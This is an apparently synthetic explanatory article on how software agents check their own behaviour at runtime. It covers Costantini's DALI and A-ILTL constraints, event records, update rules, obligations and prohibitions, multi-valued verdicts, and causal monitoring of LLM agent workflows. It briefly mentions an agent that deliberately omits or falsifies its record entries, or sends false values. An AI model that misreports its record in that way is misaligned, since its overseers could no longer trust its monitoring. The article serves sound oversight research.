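# How an agent can check its own behaviour while it runs, using a record of past events and simple constraints

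## What it means for an agent to check itself while it runs

In runtime self-checking, a software agent keeps a dated record of what has happened to it and what it has done, and tests that record against a set of conditions while it works. The conditions describe behaviour that its designers want to rule out, such as taking an action when a rule forbade it or failing to take a required one. Stefania Costantini, a computer scientist at the University of L'Aquila in Italy, developed the idea with several co-authors from about 2009. Their agents were logic programs, which are sets of if-then rules from which an interpreter draws conclusions. Researchers now try related methods on agents that use a language model and act by calling programs and services.

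### The basic terms

An agent, in this literature, is a program that goes on interacting with its surroundings. It takes in messages and measurements, draws conclusions from them and acts, sometimes in response to something and sometimes on its own initiative. Costantini, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring Agent Properties under Arbitrary Sequences of Incoming Events*, write it as a tuple of four parts:

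$$Ag = \langle P_{Ag}, E, I, A \rangle$$

Here $P_{Ag}$ is the agent's program, $E$ the set of external events it can perceive, $I$ the set of internal events (conclusions the agent can reach and then react to) and $A$ the set of actions it can perform. An *event* is anything from $E$, $I$ or $A$ that the agent notes as having happened at a certain time. For example, a thermometer reading, the conclusion that the room is too cold and switching on the heater are all events. A single list can therefore hold all of them, and a condition can link a reading to the action that should follow it.

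That list is the *record*. It contains the agent's time-stamped past events and separates those that still describe the present from those that newer events have made outdated. Other authors call it a history, a trace or a log.

A *constraint* is a condition on the record, or on the agent's present state, that should hold while the agent runs. Constraints supplement the agent's program without replacing any of it. Costantini (2021), in *Self-checking Logical Agents*, calls the ordinary rules the object layer and the constraints the check layer. This separation distinguishes her method from METATEM, an older language by Howard Barringer, Michael Fisher and others, from which she took much of her notation. A METATEM rule specifies what the agent should do if its past meets a given condition. A constraint in the check layer is instead a test of how the program's ordinary work went, though the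 designer may attach a repair for the agent to attempt when the test fails.

The *monitor* is the component that tests constraints against the record. It can be a separate program that observes the agent from outside, but in Costantini's work it is part of the agent. *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2024) describes the constraints themselves as acting as monitors within the agent's normal operation.

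The *verdict* is the monitor's result at a given moment: satisfied, violated or not yet decided. *Self-checking Logical Agents* (Costantini 2013), a two-page summary with the same title as the longer text, gives the example of a person who wants to lose five kilograms between 15 May and 10 June. Each weighing is an event, and the dated list of weighings is the record. The verdict stays undecided until 10 June unless the person loses the five kilograms sooner.

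Not everyone lists the third verdict separately. In the longer text, Costantini counts an undecided constraint as holding for the time being, and calls the point in the run when the answer becomes final the "crucial state". For the diet, that is 10 June at the latest. Some constraints, such as "never again after today", have no crucial state, because however long the agent has complied, it could still violate them tomorrow.

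### The temporal operators in words

Words like "until", "never" and "again" need exact meanings before a program can test them. Costantini and her co-authors take these meanings from linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced into computer science in 1977. In LTL, a run is a single sequence of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$, and each formula is either true or false at a given position in the sequence.

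The definition of a state varies between systems. In 2010, Costantini and colleagues defined state $s_i$ as a snapshot of the agent after its $i$-th step, made up of the record so far, the program as it then stands (an agent that learns can change its own rules) and the meaning of that program. Time therefore advances when an event occurs. A property that holds after one event continues to hold until the next, since the agent knows the world only through the events it perceives. But people who write constraints think in minutes and days, so in the 2021 text Costantini pairs every state with a reading from the agent's internal clock.

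The constraints mostly use five operators. The meanings below follow the formal definitions in *Runtime Verification of Agent Properties* (Costantini, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2009). The symbols $\varphi$ and $\psi$ stand for any conditions.

| Operator | Written | True at the present state if | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | $G\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is true now and in every later state | the cold room stays within its temperature range |
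| never | $N\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is true neither now nor in any later state | the stock falls below the reserve |
| eventually | $F\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is true now or in some later state | the parcel reaches the customer |
| once in the past | $\hat{F}\varphi$ | $\varphi$ was true in some earlier state | the customer has paid |
| since | $\varphi\,\hat{S}\,\psi$ | $\psi$ was true in some earlier state and $\varphi$ has been true from then on | the alarm has stayed on since the agent set it |

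The first three are really one operator with "not" in different places. "Never $\varphi$" means that it is not the case that eventually $\varphi$, and "always $\varphi$" means that it is not the case that eventually not-$\varphi$:

$$N\varphi = \neg F\varphi \qquad\qquad G\varphi = \neg F\neg\varphi$$

"Since" is the awkward one. The formal definition in the 2009 paper, with $\sigma$ for the run and $i$ for the present position in it, is

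$$\langle\sigma,i\rangle \models \varphi\,\hat{S}\,\psi \;\iff\; \exists k\,(1\le k\le i)\ \langle\sigma,i-k\rangle\models\psi \ \text{ and }\ \forall j\,(1\le j<k)\ \langle\sigma,i-j\rangle\models\varphi$$

The formula holds if $\psi$ was true in some state $k$ steps back and $\varphi$ was true in every state strictly between that one and the present. The verbal description that Costantini and colleagues give beside their list of operators is stricter, because it also requires $\varphi$ in the earlier state and in the present one. Suppose the alarm goes off in the present state. The constraint then fails immediately under the verbal description, but only at the next state under the formula, and if states advance with events, the next state may not come for a long time. Anyone building a monitor therefore has to choose between the two definitions.

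The operators that look backwards have a practical advantage, which is that the record already contains the answer. Whether the customer has paid is something the agent can look up. "Eventually" and "always" concern states that do not exist yet, so the monitor may have to wait. Many useful constraints mix the two, with a condition about what has happened on the left and a requirement on the future on the right. One of Costantini's own examples, with its time limit left off, is that every order must lead to a delivery:

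$$G(\text{order received} \Rightarrow F\ \text{product delivered})$$

Her later operators also carry start and end times, so that a designer can write "within five days" where plain LTL has only "eventually".

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists divide properties of this kind into *safety* properties, which require that some bad state never occurs, and *liveness* properties, which require that some good state eventually occurs. Costantini links liveness to achievement goals, such as delivering a parcel, and safety to maintenance goals, such as keeping a cold room cold.

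The two behave differently under a monitor because the record is always finite and an agent may run indefinitely. One bad event permanently refutes a safety property, but no amount of good behaviour proves it, so on an endless run the only final verdict a monitor can reach is "violated". For a plain "eventually" property, such as the parcel eventually arriving, the only possible final verdict is "satisfied", because a parcel that hasn't arrived might still come later. No finite record can refute the order constraint above, because a late delivery can still arrive, or confirm it, because another order can always come in.

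A deadline removes most of the difficulty. The requirement "delivered within five days" is violated at a definite moment, the end of the fifth day without a delivery, so strictly speaking it is a safety property, despite its wording. A monitor can therefore report that the agent has omitted a required action only if the action has a time limit. The monitor also needs a clock, because an action that never happens adds nothing to the record.

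These definitions leave open whether checking happens at design time or at runtime. Design-time checking examines the program, or a model of it, before the agent starts running, to establish that a property holds in every possible run. Runtime checking examines only the current run and the events that actually occur in it, so it guarantees nothing about other runs. Costantini regards the two as complementary and recommends using them together.

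### DALI, and the papers behind the method

The method grew out of a programming language. *Towards Active Logic Programming* (Costantini, 1999) introduced DALI, an extension of Prolog-style logic programming. An ordinary logic program runs only when someone queries it. A DALI program also contains reactive rules, which fire when an event occurs. For example, when it rains, the agent opens its umbrella if it has one. Conclusions can also trigger reactions. In one of the paper's examples, Henry is happy on a sunny day, and being happy makes him sing. For that to work without a query, the interpreter has to check from time to time whether "happy" holds. An agent can also react to its own actions, as Anne does when she decides to go out by car and then asks her friend Susan to join her. Once the agent has reacted to an event, DALI records the event as a past event, which later rules can consult.

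In the first version, from 1999, "past" meant only "has happened", because Costantini deliberately left time out. A few years later, Costantini and Tocchio's *The DALI Logic Programming Agent-Oriented Language* described a language in which every event and action has a time-stamp. DALI is unusual in having internal events, which are conclusions the agent re-tests at intervals. *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (2014), which presents a rival agent model, likens DALI's external and past events to a KGP agent's present and past observations. It finds no KGP counterpart to internal events, only a separate control theory that decides which step comes next. DALI thus already had the dated memory and the repeated testing of conclusions that an agent needs to check itself.

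In 2006, Costantini and Arianna Tocchio presented a first paper on checking behaviour from memory. The temporal operators come from the 2009 paper, which Costantini wrote with Pierangelo Dell'Acqua, Luís Moniz Pereira and Panagiota Tsintza. In that paper, the agent periodically tests its rules and, depending on the outcome, takes corrective action, which may include changing its own program. One rule forbids an agent to drop an unachieved goal before its deadline. Costantini and colleagues reported that their implementation was incomplete, and they made no claim about its speed.

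The 2010 paper, on which Tocchio replaced Tsintza as a co-author, made the record central. Its constraints refer to events that have already happened and to events that the agent expects. Costantini and colleagues wanted to verify that an agent behaves correctly "without stopping its life", since an agent that learns, or that meets events in an order nobody foresaw, can go wrong long after its designers have finished testing it. They also wanted to keep the constraints simple so that the agent could check them easily and efficiently while busy with other things, because a check that takes too long amounts to stopping the agent.

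The 2010 paper contains definitions and small examples but no timings, so it is hard to judge from it how well they met the second aim. At that point simplicity was a design principle. The paper covers only the reliability of a single agent, which they assume is not malicious. They contrast this with the work of Marco Alberti and others, who used similar constraints to police the messages between agents in an open society, where a participant might well misbehave.

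The later papers mostly refine the language. An invited paper of 2012, the summary of 2013 and the text that Costantini posted in 2021 are all titled *Self-checking Logical Agents*. The 2013 and 2021 texts present A-ILTL, an "agent-oriented" version of LTL whose operators carry time intervals, and report a prototype in DALI. To limit the computation that checks require, Costantini does not allow one interval operator inside another, and argues that with this restriction the logic is no more complex than ordinary LTL. Costantini and De Gasperis (2014) continued this work in *Runtime Self-Checking via Temporal (Meta-)Axioms for Assurance of Logical Agent Systems*, a paper for the Italian Conference on Computational Logic.

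By 2020 the motive had widened to include agents on which people's lives and welfare may depend. These agents are the starting point of the paper on trustworthy and ethical behaviour, which dates from that year but was posted online only in 2024. The paper supplements the constraints over time with rules that permit or block a single action according to the agent's role and situation. For example, an agent may shoot an enemy in a video game but not in the street. The machinery checks whether the agent keeps to these rules, but Costantini leaves open which ethical principles a designer should put into them.

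## The record: what the agent notes, keeps and discards

A monitor tests constraints against the record, so it cannot check an event that the agent never wrote down or has since deleted. Even a well-written constraint can therefore give a wrong verdict if the record is incomplete.

### What the agent writes down

In the 2010 design of Costantini and colleagues, the agent enters each event in its record in the form

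$$X^{P}_{Y} : T_i$$

where $X$ is the event, the superscript marks it as past, $Y$ gives its kind ($E$ for an external event, $I$ for a conclusion, $A$ for an action) and $T_i$ is the time-stamp of this particular occurrence. For example, $\text{open}^P_A : 9{:}10$ means that the agent performed the action "open" at 9:10. An agent that opens the same door five times makes five entries.

The time-stamp is defined as the time at which the event happened, but the agent makes the entry when it perceives the event. These times coincide for the agent's own actions but may differ for external events. If a customer sends an order at 4:55 and the agent reads it at 5:10, whether a rule about orders placed before 5:00 applies depends on which time the agent records. Costantini and colleagues do not separate the two times, so the designer has to choose which one to record.

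The record should also include the agent's conclusions, even though they are only steps in its own reasoning. Costantini, Dell'Acqua and Pereira explain in *A Multi-Level Time-Committed Framework for Evolving Agents* that each agent interprets changes in the world based on its own knowledge and experience. Two agents with the same thermometer reading may disagree about whether the room is too cold. If the record shows only the reading and that the heater was turned on, no constraint can require the agent to turn on the heater only after concluding that the room is cold.

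Some errors consist entirely of internal events. The same chapter, like the 2009 paper, includes a check for goals that the agent has dropped without achieving them. Dropping a goal sends no message and moves nothing, so an outside observer can't distinguish an agent that has given up from one that is still waiting for an opportunity to pursue the goal. The monitor can detect the error only if the agent recorded that it dropped the goal.

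The agent's checks also add entries to the record. When the agent finds a dropped goal $g$ at time $t$, it raises its level of commitment to its goals and records the change, so later rules can refer to it. In another of the chapter's examples, the agent finds during a check that another agent has been reliable over an interval, and records the result. A separate rule then uses this entry to raise the level of trust in that agent.

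### The two stores and the update rules

An entry can be true of the past and misleading about the present. Yesterday's temperature reading is still a correct record of yesterday, but an agent deciding whether to heat a room needs today's. Costantini and colleagues therefore divide the record, which they call the history $H$, into two stores:

$$H = \langle P, PNV \rangle$$

$P$ contains the past events that still describe the present state of the world as the agent perceives it, and $PNV$ contains the rest. The paper mentions a model of human memory with short-term and long-term stores, proposed by the psychologists Atkinson and Shiffrin in 1968. The resemblance is loose, because age does not decide where an entry goes. If an agent closes a door and nobody touches it for three years, the closing stays in $P$ all that time.

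An event leaves $P$ when a newer event makes it outdated. The newer event may be of the same kind, as with two temperature readings, or of a related kind, as when opening a door outdates an earlier closing. The designer states these relations in update rules. For the door, the rule in the 2010 paper amounts to

$$\text{close}_A : t_1 \;\triangleleft\; \text{open}_A : t_2,\ \{t_1 < t_2\}$$

If the condition in braces holds, the entry on the right outdates the entry on the left, which is then no longer valid. A rule may have several entries on each side and several conditions.

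When a new event $X$ occurs, the agent adds it to $P$ and applies all the update rules to the result. Let $PC$ be the set of update rules and $F$ the set of entries that they retire:

$$S = P \cup \{X^P\} \qquad\qquad F = PC(S)$$

$$P' = S \setminus F \qquad\qquad PNV' = PNV \cup F$$

The new $P'$ is everything in $S$ except the retired entries, and those move to $PNV'$. The update itself deletes nothing.

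Costantini and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls a door. The agent may open the door only if it is closed, and close it only if it is open. The agent has no sensor, so it treats the door as closed if $P$ contains a closing and as open if $P$ contains an opening. The table shows how the record changes over three events.

| New event | $S$ | $F$ | New $P$ | New $PNV$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
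| close, 9:00 | close 9:00 | nothing | close 9:00 | empty |
| open, 9:10 | close 9:00, open 9:10 | close 9:00 | open 9:10 | close 9:00 |
| close, 9:30 | open 9:10, close 9:30 | open 9:10 | close 9:30 | close 9:00, open 9:10 |

The last line needs a second rule, under which a closing removes an earlier opening from $P$. The paper gives only the reverse rule, for an opening. With that rule alone, after 9:30 $P$ would contain both an opening and a closing, and the agent would treat both actions as allowed. The definition moves only the entries that the rules name, so even replacing an old temperature reading with a new one requires a rule.

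The rules also need the condition $t_1 < t_2$. Without it, each entry would outdate the other, so the two rules would retire both at 9:10 and leave $P$ empty. The clock must be precise enough to give an opening and a closing different time-stamps. If the time-stamps are the same, neither entry is earlier and both stay in $P$.

An empty $P$ also causes a problem at the start, because the agent has no memory of closing or opening the door and may therefore do neither. The designer has to supply the entry for 9:00 by hand. *What is a Trace?* (Reger and Havelund, 2016), a talk on how monitoring tools represent runs, raises the more general problem that a trace may begin part-way through a run, in which case the monitor lacks the past that its constraints refer to.

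### A consistent record can be wrong

The door example assumes, as Costantini and colleagues state, that nobody else touches the door. If the agent opens it at 9:10 and a visitor closes it at 9:20 without the agent perceiving it, $P$ still contains only the opening. Every entry and time-stamp is correct, but no new entry causes the update rules to retire the old one, so the agent treats the closed door as open.

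If somebody asks the agent to open the door at 9:25, it refuses, because its record doesn't show that the door has been closed since it was last opened. Shortly afterwards, a constraint that the door must not stay open for more than fifteen minutes triggers a false alarm, although the door was open for only ten. The agent can also miss a real violation, which is worse. If it closes the door for the night and the visitor opens it again, the agent treats the constraint that the door stays closed at night as satisfied, even though the door is open.

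If a visitor closes a door that the agent opened, better update rules cannot correct the agent's record, because they only rearrange entries the agent has already made. The door needs a sensor to record the visitor's action as an external event, and the designer needs to add a rule that an external closing cancels the agent's earlier entry for opening the door. The record is then only as reliable as the sensor. The record can also be wrong without a visitor if the agent logs an action that had no effect, such as trying to close a jammed door. These are unintentional errors, and a record-keeper that deliberately omits or falsifies entries is a further problem.

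### How forgetting changes a verdict

Some constraints are about how often something happened, and the latest version of an event isn't enough to check them. Suppose an agent may try to log in to a supplier's website no more than three times in any hour. If it tries at 10:00, 10:20, 10:40 and 10:50, the fourth attempt breaks the rule, but the monitor can detect this only if the agent has kept a record of the earlier attempts.

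| What the agent keeps | Attempts visible at 10:50 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| every attempt | 10:00, 10:20, 10:40, 10:50 | violated |
| only the latest attempt | 10:50 | satisfied |
| the latest attempt and the two before it | 10:20, 10:40, 10:50 | satisfied |

Costantini and colleagues foresaw the need for such counts. They keep $PNV$ partly to find out how often an agent has performed an action, when it first and last did so, and what the average temperature was over a period. But their formal definition of a constraint takes past events only from $P$. If each login attempt replaces the previous one in $P$, a counting rule in that form counts only one attempt and can never be violated.

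A designer can let constraints read $PNV$ as well, or can write the update rule with the count in mind:

$$\text{attempt}_A : t_1 \;\triangleleft\; \text{attempt}_A : t_2,\ \{t_2 - t_1 \ge 60\ \text{minutes}\}$$

With this rule, a new attempt retires only attempts at least an hour older. At 10:50 all four are still in $P$, and the monitor reports the violation. The designer has in effect decided that an attempt from half an hour ago still counts as current, which is reasonable because that attempt limits what the agent may do next.

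Deletion raises the same difficulty for $PNV$. An agent may run indefinitely, but its storage is finite. Costantini and colleagues noted in 2010 that the agent will have to delete older or less relevant events from $PNV$, but they did not pursue the question. They do the same in the chapter on time-committed agents. Costantini and De Gasperis (2013) later reported in *Memory, experience and adaptation in logical agents* that they had been developing "a comprehensive approach to memory management" for DALI.

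The effect of a deletion depends on the constraint. If a rule limits how often something may happen, a missing entry can hide a violation, as in the last line of the table. If a rule requires something to have happened first, a missing entry can make a permitted action look forbidden. For example, suppose the agent may ship goods only to customers who have paid. If it has deleted the record of an old payment, a permitted shipment to that customer looks like a violation. An entry is therefore "less relevant" only relative to a particular set of constraints.

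When the designer knows the constraints in advance, the agent may need only a small record. The login rule requires only the last four attempts, because the newest one breaks the rule exactly when the attempt three places before it falls within the same hour. For this rule, the agent can safely delete everything older. But Costantini and her co-authors also want agents to learn new rules while they run, including rules for checking themselves. If at noon such an agent adopts a limit of ten attempts a day, it cannot apply that limit to the whole day after deleting the morning's attempts. Neither the 2010 paper nor the chapter resolves this conflict between deleting entries safely and learning new constraints.

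### Recording states as well as changes

Costantini's record is a list of events, from which the agent works out the present state. Other designs store the state directly. In 2026, Ancona, Daoui and colleagues, in *The Secret Life of Traces*, proposed a general format in which a trace consists of the event that starts the run, a sequence of pairs and a final state:

$$[(State_0, Changer_0), (State_1, Changer_1), \ldots, (State_n, Changer_n)]$$

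A changer is anything that changes the state of the system, including an internal step such as a decision. Either half of a pair may be missing, and a time-stamp counts as part of the state. For the door, the sequence would be (closed, open), (open, close) and so on.

The format also includes a relation that gives, for each state and changer, the set of states that can follow. The agent could use this relation to detect the visitor. After the agent opens the door, the next state should be "open". If the next pair begins with "closed", something happened that the trace does not contain. However, this test works only if the state comes from a measurement. A logger that copies the agent's beliefs into the state will copy the mistake too.

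Ancona and colleagues adopted pairs of states and changers because people use traces for different purposes. An explanation needs both; for example, explaining why an agent went to a restaurant requires knowing that it was hungry and that the fridge was empty. For learning, their trace contains only states, because a separate learning program chooses the changers. For runtime verification, it contains only changers, because the monitor compares observed events with a specification. The monitor can then check a constraint such as "no shipment before payment", but it can check a constraint on a quantity, such as "the stock never falls below the reserve", only if every change in the stock also appears as an event.

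Recording everything produces a lot of material. Ancona and colleagues print the log of one reasoning cycle of a simple cleaning robot, which moves around a grid looking for garbage. The twenty-line fragment includes the robot's beliefs, its plans, what it perceived and which event it chose to handle. They regard only the robot's change of position as relevant to a monitor. They propose logging everything once and filtering it afterwards. Depending on the constraint, the filter may let through perceptions, messages, actions or important internal steps such as adopting a goal. Every entry in the fragment also has the same time-stamp, to the second, so the door agent's condition $t_1 < t_2$ could not order any two of them.

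The constraints that the monitor has to test thus determine what a record must contain. Reger and Havelund say that a record usually contains the events' names and some ordering between them, and optionally time-stamps and data. The monitor needs time-stamps to test the login rule or any constraint with a deadline, but not to test constraints about order alone. Reger and Havelund add that a trace may need to include information about uncertainty. This would be useful for the door agent, because its entry "open 9:10" becomes less reliable with every minute that somebody else could have used the door.

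### Records spread over several agents

When several agents work together and each keeps its own record, there may be no single order of events, and each agent can act only on what has reached it. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) builds a constraint language on this limit. An event is *causally visible* to an agent if a chain of steps leads from that event to the agent's current one. Each link in the chain is either the next step of the same agent or a message from sender to receiver. If no chain connects two events in either direction, the model leaves them unordered.

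Bollig's main example is a group of agents that review a change to a computer program. A TestRunner runs the tests, a Security agent looks for vulnerabilities, and a Committer decides whether to merge the change into the main program. The Committer evaluates a condition before it acts, so the verdict chooses the next step instead of raising an alarm afterwards. The part of the condition about the test results is

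$$@\text{TestRunner}\big((status \neq \text{failed} \wedge status \neq \text{pending})\ S\ status = \text{passed}\big)$$

The operator $@\text{TestRunner}$ moves the evaluation to the latest TestRunner event visible to the Committer. From there, "since" ($S$) looks back through the TestRunner's own events for a pass with no later failure or "pending". In this logic, "since" includes the present event, a point Costantini's "since" leaves ambiguous, so a failure makes the condition false immediately.

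The TestRunner sets its status to "pending" when it starts on a new version of the change. An earlier pass then stops counting, as it would under an update rule, although no entry moves between stores. The condition also requires the latest visible test result to be for the version that the Committer is about to merge.

Suppose the tests pass and the report reaches the Committer. A later test fails, but the message about it is still on its way when the Committer decides. The condition is true, so the Committer merges the change. A monitor with one central log, ordered by the time of sending, would have detected the failure and blocked the merge. Bollig's logic gives the correct verdict on what the Committer could have known, but the change is still faulty. The definition of the logic makes this limitation explicit. A designer could make the Committer ask for a fresh report and wait for the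 answer, but a test might still fail just after the TestRunner replies.

To decide what is visible, each agent keeps a *vector clock*, a list of counters showing how many events it can see from each agent. Every message carries the sender's counters. Suppose the pass report is the TestRunner's third event and the failure report its fifth. After the pass report arrives, the Committer's counter for the TestRunner is 3. When the failure report arrives with a 5, the Committer replaces what it had stored about the TestRunner, and the condition becomes false. If the failure report arrives first, the Committer keeps that newer information when the pass report arrives, because 3 is lower than 5.

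The agents do not need to store the whole history for this. The truth of a "since" formula follows from the present event and the formula's truth value one step earlier:

$$\varphi\,S\,\psi \;\equiv\; \psi \vee \big(\varphi \wedge Y(\varphi\,S\,\psi)\big)$$

where $Y$ means "at the previous event of the same agent". Each agent therefore keeps only the latest visible truth value of every part of every condition, for every agent, along with a few selected data values. The counters are the exception, as they grow for as long as the run continues. The memory saving has the drawback already noted for the login rule, because truth values for today's conditions do not answer a condition that somebody adds tomorrow.

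Bollig proved that the value an agent computes always agrees with the definition of the logic, and checked the central argument with the proof assistant Lean. The proof assumes that each message delivers the sender's counters and truth values intact, so it does not cover an agent that sends false ones.

When writing such conditions, it is easy to refer to the wrong agent's history. Bollig had a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-6 Astra, write a condition for a chain of four agents. The last agent would evaluate the condition to check whether the first agent's latest pass was still valid. In one of three runs, the coding agent at first put "since" outside the $@$ operator, so the condition was evaluated over the last agent's past events instead of the first agent's. The coding agent found the mistake through its own tests. After corrections, all three versions gave the right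 answer for all 27 possible sequences of three status updates.

The data attached to each message grows with the number of agents. In the four-agent code review, Bollig measured 1.2 kilobytes per message and less than 0.1 milliseconds of monitoring per event, excluding the time to encode and send the message. In a separate test with a fixed condition, the data grew from 1.1 kilobytes per message with 2 agents to 17 kilobytes with 32.

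*Causal-Temporal Event Graphs* (2026) describes a formal model in which agents build a well-formed common trace from their local behaviour, without a central coordinator. The trace remains well-formed if part of the run fails. The graphs are tree-shaped, which makes them compatible with Merkle trees, which combine digital fingerprints of the entries so that later changes to the record can be detected. This would make it possible to detect that somebody had altered the door agent's entry for 9:10, but not that the door had since closed.

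## Actions done when forbidden and actions omitted when required

An agent can break a rule by doing something or by failing to do something. If it opens a medicine cabinet without permission, it commits a *forbidden action*, or error of commission. If it has to report a fault within an hour and doesn't, the report is an *omitted action*, or error of omission. A monitor checks the same record for both, but it needs different information to find each.

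### The two definitions

Let $H_t$ be the record of everything that happened before time $t$, and let $C$ be a condition on that record. An agent violates a prohibition on action $a$ under $C$ if it does $a$ at a time when $C$ holds:

$$\text{violation at } t \iff a \text{ occurs at } t \,\wedge\, C(H_t)$$

$H_t$ leaves out the action itself, so a monitor has to test the condition before it records the action. Suppose an agent may open a door only if the door is closed. In the record that Costantini and colleagues designed, a new opening removes the earlier closing from the list of current events. If the monitor recorded the opening first, it would find no closing when it tested the condition, and would report every opening as forbidden.

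An obligation has a trigger $b$, a required action $a$ and a time limit $d$. It may also have a *breaking event* $c$, after which the obligation no longer applies. For example, an agent that must report a leak within an hour need not do so if an engineer establishes that there was no leak. If the trigger occurs at time $s$, the deadline is $s+d$, and the agent violates the obligation at the deadline if neither the action nor a breaking event has occurred by then:

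$$\text{violation at } s+d \iff b \text{ occurs at } s \,\wedge\, \neg\exists u\,\big(s<u\le s+d \,\wedge\, (a \text{ or } c \text{ occurs at } u)\big)$$

Costantini has interval operators for both patterns, one for "never between these times" and one for "at some point between these times".

The sign $\le$ means that an action exactly at the deadline is on time, so the monitor must process every event with that time-stamp before it gives a verdict. Entries can also arrive late. If the agent reported the leak a minute before the deadline but the entry reached the record a minute after it, a monitor that decided at the deadline would wrongly report a violation. Waiting briefly before each verdict reduces such mistakes but delays the report of a real violation.

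### Why an omission is harder to detect

The monitor can check for a forbidden action as soon as the action is recorded. An omission leaves no entry, so a monitor that runs only when a new event arrives won't detect the omission until the next event, which may be hours later. The monitor therefore has to set a timer when the event that creates the requirement occurs. A prohibition can also depend on time, as when a permission expires after ten minutes, but then the monitor only has to read the clock when the agent acts.

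A monitor can block a forbidden action if it tests the action before the agent carries it out. Costantini and colleagues allowed for this by giving every action an extra precondition, which fails when a constraint prevents the action. A monitor can't block an omission in the same way, because there is no act to stop, but it can remind the agent before the deadline or have another component perform the required action.

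The two kinds of violation also require different evidence. One reliable entry is enough to prove that the agent opened the cabinet. To prove that it did not send a report, the monitor needs a record that would have contained the report if it had been sent. A lost entry can therefore hide a forbidden action or make a completed duty look like an omission.

### A hospital example

The following example is invented. A software agent in a hospital controls a medicine cabinet and watches the temperature of a cold store. It has two rules:

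- It may open the cabinet only within ten minutes of an authorisation that nobody has since revoked.
- When the cold-storage alarm goes off, it must notify the pharmacist within five minutes, unless somebody cancels the alarm first.

For the cabinet rule, $C$ is the condition that no valid authorisation exists. With times in minutes,

$$C(H_t) \iff \neg\exists s\,\big(t-10\le s<t \,\wedge\, \text{authorise}:s\in H_t \,\wedge\, \neg\exists r\,(s<r<t \,\wedge\, \text{revoke}:r\in H_t)\big)$$

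For the alarm rule, $b$ is the alarm, $a$ the notice, $c$ the cancellation and $d$ five minutes. The morning goes as follows.

| Time | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | a doctor authorises an opening | none needed |
| 10:03 | the agent opens the cabinet | satisfied for this opening |
| 10:04 | the doctor revokes the authorisation | none needed |
| 10:06 | the agent opens the cabinet again | violated for this opening |
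| 10:20 | the alarm goes off | not yet decided |
| 10:25 | five minutes have passed without a notice | violated for the 10:20 alarm |
| 10:40 | the alarm goes off again | not yet decided |
| 10:42 | a nurse cancels the alarm | satisfied for the 10:40 alarm |

The opening at 10:06 comes six minutes after the authorisation, so a monitor that checked the ten-minute limit but ignored the revocation would have allowed it. A timer triggers the violation verdict at 10:25, while events trigger all the other verdicts in the table. Without the timer, the monitor would have found the violation fifteen minutes late, when the next event arrived at 10:40.

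The agent never notified anybody about the second alarm, but the last verdict is "satisfied" because the cancellation makes the formula true. Anyone measuring how often the agent notifies the pharmacist on time should count cancelled alarms separately.

Each verdict in the table concerns one opening or one alarm, but the rules cover all of them. If the cabinet rule is written as a single formula that begins with "always", it is false from 10:06 onwards, whatever the agent does afterwards. A monitor that reported only on the whole formula would then have nothing more to report about the cabinet, so it is more useful to start a separate test for each opening and each alarm.

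When each alarm is tested separately, one notice can count for more than one alarm. If alarms go off at 10:50 and 10:53 and the agent notifies the pharmacist at 10:54, the definition counts that notice for both. This may be right if both alarms come from the same refrigerator. If they come from different ones, each event needs to include the refrigerator's name, and the rule has to require a notice that names the same refrigerator as the alarm.

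### Verdicts while the run continues

Between 10:20 and 10:25 the monitor can't yet give a final verdict. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart gave the three-valued scheme for this situation a precise form. Let $u$ be the record so far, $\varphi$ the constraint, and $uw$ the record after some continuation $w$. Then

$$\text{verdict}(u,\varphi)=\begin{cases}\text{satisfied} & \text{if } uw\models\varphi \text{ for every } w\\ \text{violated} & \text{if } uw\not\models\varphi \text{ for every } w\\ \text{not yet decided} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

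A verdict is final only if no possible future could change it. But "not yet decided" covers situations that hospital staff would want to tell apart. The alarm rule as a whole is undecided at 10:15, when nothing is wrong, and also at 10:22, when an alarm has gone unanswered for two minutes. Costantini's convention doesn't distinguish these cases, because she treats any undecided constraint as holding for now.

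*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2022) uses four verdicts. It splits the undecided verdict in two, according to whether the constraint would be true if the run ended immediately. This separates a prohibition that hasn't been broken from a requirement that hasn't yet been met.

| Verdict | True if the run ended now? | Could that change? | In the hospital |
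|---|---|---|---|
| permanently satisfied | yes | no | the duty from the 10:40 alarm, after the cancellation |
| temporarily satisfied | yes | yes | the alarm rule at 10:15 |
| temporarily violated | no | yes | the alarm rule at 10:22 |
| permanently violated | no | no | the alarm rule from 10:25 |

They compute these verdicts with a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state as it reads events. For the alarm rule without the five-minute limit, the automaton needs two states, *calm* and *waiting*. It starts in *calm*, an alarm moves it to *waiting*, and a notice or a cancellation moves it back. A run satisfies the rule if it ends in *calm* and violates it if it ends in *waiting*. Because the automaton can always get from either state to the other, the verdict alternates between temporarily satisfied and temporarily violated, and never becomes permanent.

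The deadline adds a third state, *late*, which the automaton enters after five minutes in *waiting*. Nothing leads out of *late*, so the violation is permanent. The logic that De Giacomo and colleagues use can express the order of events but not clock times. To express five minutes in it, a designer would have to add clock ticks to the record as events and split *waiting* into one state for each minute left.

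Their logic also assumes that every run ends, though nobody knows in advance when. This suits their main subject, business processes such as handling a customer's order or treating a patient in an emergency ward. The end of the run works as a deadline, because a temporary violation becomes final when the case closes. An agent that runs indefinitely has no such deadline, but a designer can create one. For example, the monitor could close the record at the end of each shift and report every duty still open.

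A rule can also refer to the finer verdicts of another rule. De Giacomo and colleagues call such a rule a *metaconstraint*. One kind makes a rule apply only while another rule has a certain verdict. For example, the hospital could forbid the agent to start a routine delivery while the alarm rule is temporarily violated, so that the agent deals with the alarm first.

### Cases where the definitions need care

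If the agent notifies the pharmacist at 10:27, the rule is still violated because the deadline was 10:25. A notice two minutes late is much better than no notice, but both count as one violation. The hospital can distinguish them by adding a rule that takes effect when the agent misses the deadline. This rule might require the agent to notify both the pharmacist and the ward manager by 10:30. De Giacomo and colleagues call this a compensation constraint. They relate it to contrary-to-duty obligations, a term from philosophy and logic for obligations that apply only once somebody has violated another obligation.

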